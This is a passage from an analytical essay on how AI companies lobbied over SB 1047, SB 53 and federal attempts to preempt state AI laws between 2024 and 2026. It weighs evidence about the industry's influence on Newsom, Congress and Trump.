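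Newsom's second objection is close to a16z's argument that the state should regulate uses and not models. His first, that the bill left small models out, runs counter to a16z's complaint that it would reach too many small companies. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the rest of his veto message that the bill's weakness was not his real reason for vetoing it.

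Supporters of the bill blamed the industry for the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told the Los Angeles Times, in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), that the veto showed the "enduring power and influence" of technology companies. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called it the result of a pressure campaign, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* took the same view. Kloczko comes closer to offering evidence by listing four other bills that TechNet opposed and Newsom vetoed that year. But he doesn't say how many bills Newsom signed over TechNet's opposition, so the list can't show how often the group got its way.

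The lobbying failed in the legislature, where the bill passed easily, but succeeded with Governor Newsom, who vetoed it. Newsom had his own reasons to protect the state's largest industry, and he was also hearing from Pelosi and a former adviser of his. The campaign quite likely helped, if only by making a veto respectable among Democrats, but no published document shows that he would have signed the bill without it.

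### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state on AI rules. Wiener used their recommendations in a narrower bill, SB 53. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published by Transformer, described the bill as watered down to avoid alarming the industry. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law mainly requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and issue transparency reports, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026).

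SB 53 also singles out the developers of the largest models, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticized most. He evidently could accept a law based on model size if it demanded less. The cost to companies is therefore a more convincing explanation for the veto than the danger of small models, but we can't tell from this whether lobbyists persuaded him that the cost was too high or he reached that conclusion himself.

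Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which resembles the part of the company's 2024 proposal that let developers write their own safety plans. OpenAI was hiring more lobbyists in California that summer. In December 2024, a16z partner Martin Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation, according to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024). Eight months later, his firm helped start Leading the Future.

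## The attempts to override state AI laws from Washington

Fang mentions preemption only briefly, in his August 2025 article. Six weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The companies' written requests to the White House and other reporters' interviews with lobbyists show more about who wanted to override the states and why their attempts kept failing.

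### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules in May 2024, in a post for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the idea gained momentum in early 2025, when the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan and several companies asked for preemption.

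OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework. Meta wanted to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda. Google asked for one national framework for frontier models, and Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress to preempt state restrictions on developing models. The trade group TechNet proposed a moratorium, but only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards existed. Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention preemption.

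In May 2025 the House of Representatives went further than any of them had asked. By a single vote, it passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who championed the moratorium, had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

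An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" and came from a16z. The lobbyist said the largest companies also wanted it but worried that asking would look greedy. That fits how they campaigned. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) describes them mostly leaving the public argument to groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, while the Financial Times reported that a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium. American Edge, a group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertising.

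Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, everything in such a bill has to be mainly about the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to money. His version added $500 million to a federal program that pays for broadband in underserved areas, and a state that took any of it would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. A state that took the money and kept enforcing those laws could also lose its share of the program's existing $42.5 billion. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, accepted this, which shocked people lobbying against the moratorium.

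Cruz's condition would have put the most pressure on poor and rural states, many of them Republican. Obsolete points out that Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the broadband program, but the money equaled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's.

Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican senators who broke with their party objected that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and take power from the states. The industry was divided too, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times.

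Since every Democrat opposed the tax bill, Republicans could lose only three senators and still pass it, and at least four had told Bloomberg they had reservations about the moratorium. Cruz tried to win over one of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a new law protecting musicians from unauthorized AI imitation. He offered to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. But exempt laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that would have given companies grounds to challenge them in court. Blackburn accepted the deal, then abandoned it and joined two Democrats and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no.

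The 99 to 1 vote makes the opposition look firmer than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, presumably because he could see it had lost, and shortly before the vote, Blackburn had been ready to accept a five-year ban. If their deal had held, the vote could have been close.

### The defense bill

Congress passes a bill authorizing military programs every year, and that bill is an attractive place to attach measures that could not pass alone. By November 17, 2025, House Republican leaders were considering using it to preempt state AI laws, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a study by the Center for American Progress. Trump endorsed the plan that month.

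David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the effort. Birnbaum and Sheehey report in *Tech industry drive to block state AI laws hits wall in Congress* that Meta, OpenAI, Google and a16z had all argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. Some drafts in circulation would have replaced state rules with narrow federal ones, which addressed one complaint about the moratorium.

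The defense committees in both chambers resisted adding preemption to the defense bill, and Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025) describes a coalition of more than 250 organizations that lobbied against the plan. A defense bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its sponsors would have needed support from Democrats as well as unhappy Republicans. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

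### The executive order of December 2025

Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress, or an agency rule authorized by Congress can override state law. The order therefore uses indirect methods. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* (Ghavi, Glucksman and Katsuki, 2025) lists these as lawsuits, new interpretations of existing law, conditions on federal funding, and a proposal for Congress to legislate.

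Under the order, the attorney general sets up a task force to sue states whose AI laws are more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department lists the laws it considers a problem. To win a lawsuit, the Justice Department would have to show that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution, perhaps by burdening interstate trade, as a16z had argued about SB 1047. Trump also threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states with AI laws, though the Senate had just refused to authorize much the same pressure. A state that lost a grant could ask a court whether Congress had allowed that condition.

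California Governor Gavin Newsom accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con" in his office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported a more specific concern, that Sacks had helped shape the order while government paperwork let him keep hundreds of technology investments. Other Democratic governors said little. Truthout's *Why Are Dem Governors Staying Silent About Trump's Attack* noted that industry lobbyists had met with them days before, though the meeting is weak evidence of why they stayed silent.

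Six months later, there was no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order, according to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. The order seems to have mattered mainly as a message to Republicans. In Utah, a bill modeled on the California and New York safety laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed". The Republican speaker of Florida's House refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill because, he said, Trump wanted the federal government to be in charge.

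### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI began focusing more on the states. Bordelon (2026) reported for Politico, in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that Chris Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, calls the plan "reverse federalism". The company tries to get enough state legislatures to pass similar safety laws, acceptable to the industry, that the laws amount to a national standard.

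OpenAI eventually endorsed California's SB 53, and New York passed a comparable law. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill with similar requirements plus independent audits, while Anthropic supported a competing bill, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy*. By mid-June 2026, a bill matching the description of the one OpenAI backed had passed the Illinois legislature almost unanimously and was awaiting the governor's signature.

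Gizmodo concludes that the companies are "dictating their own rules". The evidence for that is thin, at least in California, where OpenAI endorsed a bill that Scott Wiener had already written. A company can endorse a law because it helped shape it, or because the law was going to pass anyway and a stricter one might follow. The Illinois bill went further than the California and New York laws by requiring audits, so OpenAI's strategy hasn't stopped the requirements from growing.

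### Do the states' rules conflict?

Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of government affairs, warned in June 2025 of a future in which "50 different states have enacted 50 conflicting approaches" to AI safety. PolitiFact reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said a month earlier that it was hard to work out "how to comply with 50 different sets of regulations". Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, argued that a national standard would help smaller companies in particular.

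There is little evidence that state AI laws conflict in the sense that one state requires what another forbids. When Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, answered that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI. He gave no case in which a company could not obey two states at once. Colorado told companies to keep hiring data so they could prove they had not discriminated. This appears to conflict with California's law, which lets people have their data deleted, but that law also lets companies keep data that another law requires them to keep.

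Winters and Weiland add that most AI bills never become law. Of 1,065 state bills active in 2025, governors had signed 219 by August, 62% of them in states that Trump won in 2024. Many only set up task forces or provided funding. In a separate count, six of the 56 bills that would regulate private companies across industries had passed.

These numbers are good evidence against the idea of a thousand new regulations, but they don't fully refute the companies' argument, because rules can be expensive to follow even when they don't contradict each other. With 57 definitions, a company may need a lawyer to work out which laws cover its product, and a startup can afford that less easily than Google. The count of six also leaves out laws about particular uses, such as chatbots for children, and at least six more states passed chatbot laws in the first half of 2026.

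The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is least convincing for frontier safety laws, which apply only to large developers and have so far been similar to one another. OpenAI's plan depends on that similarity. Wiener said in 2024 that the companies had also warned of a patchwork before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that Congress still hadn't passed a national privacy law, partly because the same companies kept blocking it.

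### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which paired preemption with federal rules. ArcaMax reported that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year. In return, states would have lost some of their power over AI for three years.

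Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, writes that the draft federal AI bill barred new state AI regulations, but the bill was narrower than that suggests. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it did not apply to state laws on how companies use AI after release, such as rules for companion chatbots, or to general laws that also cover AI. It could have overridden existing state laws on AI developers, including three on frontier developers.

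More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. They wrote that Congress would be overriding state rules without a federal framework to replace them. They were wrong about catastrophic risk, for which the draft required audits, but their objection was fair for the other subjects they named, such as models trained on copyrighted work. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

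Shaw also reports that a nonprofit connected to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that lobbies for preemption, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet companies including Google and Nvidia. The aides returned four days before Obernolte and Trahan released the draft. The draft must have been mostly written before the trip, which is therefore better evidence of the industry's access than of its influence on the text.

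Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the proposal and, in July, introduced it as the FRONTIER Act with four other representatives (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, this version would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

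Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws: a revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model; and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had passed. If one did, companies could face federal oversight on top of the state rules they had wanted to escape.

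### What the defeats say about lobbying

The industry persuaded the administration and Republican leaders to put the moratorium into the president's most important bill, and to try again five months later, but it couldn't hold enough votes. Some senators, such as Josh Hawley of Missouri, disliked giving large technology companies special treatment, and others cared about states' rights. Together with the Democrats, they had a majority.

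That alliance has had the easier task. Lobbyists usually benefit when Congress does nothing, because they only have to stop a bill. But to preempt state laws, the companies need Congress to pass a law, and their opponents can win through deadlock. The defeats therefore don't show that the industry is weak in general. When it was trying to block a bill, SB 1047, it needed only one governor's veto.

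The AI industry may also have lost allies by the way it pursued the moratorium. A consultant to the opponents told Obsolete that attaching the moratorium to Trump's tax bill had made it harder for national Democrats to oppose any state AI law. Nancy Pelosi had spoken out against California's SB 1047, but New York's U.S. senators took no position on their state's AI safety bill, which became law.

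Trump has been easier to persuade than Congress. In May 2026 he canceled the signing of an order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of new models. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, credits pressure from the industry, and Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it". But any win for the executives lasted only a few weeks, because in June he issued an order calling for such a voluntary system.
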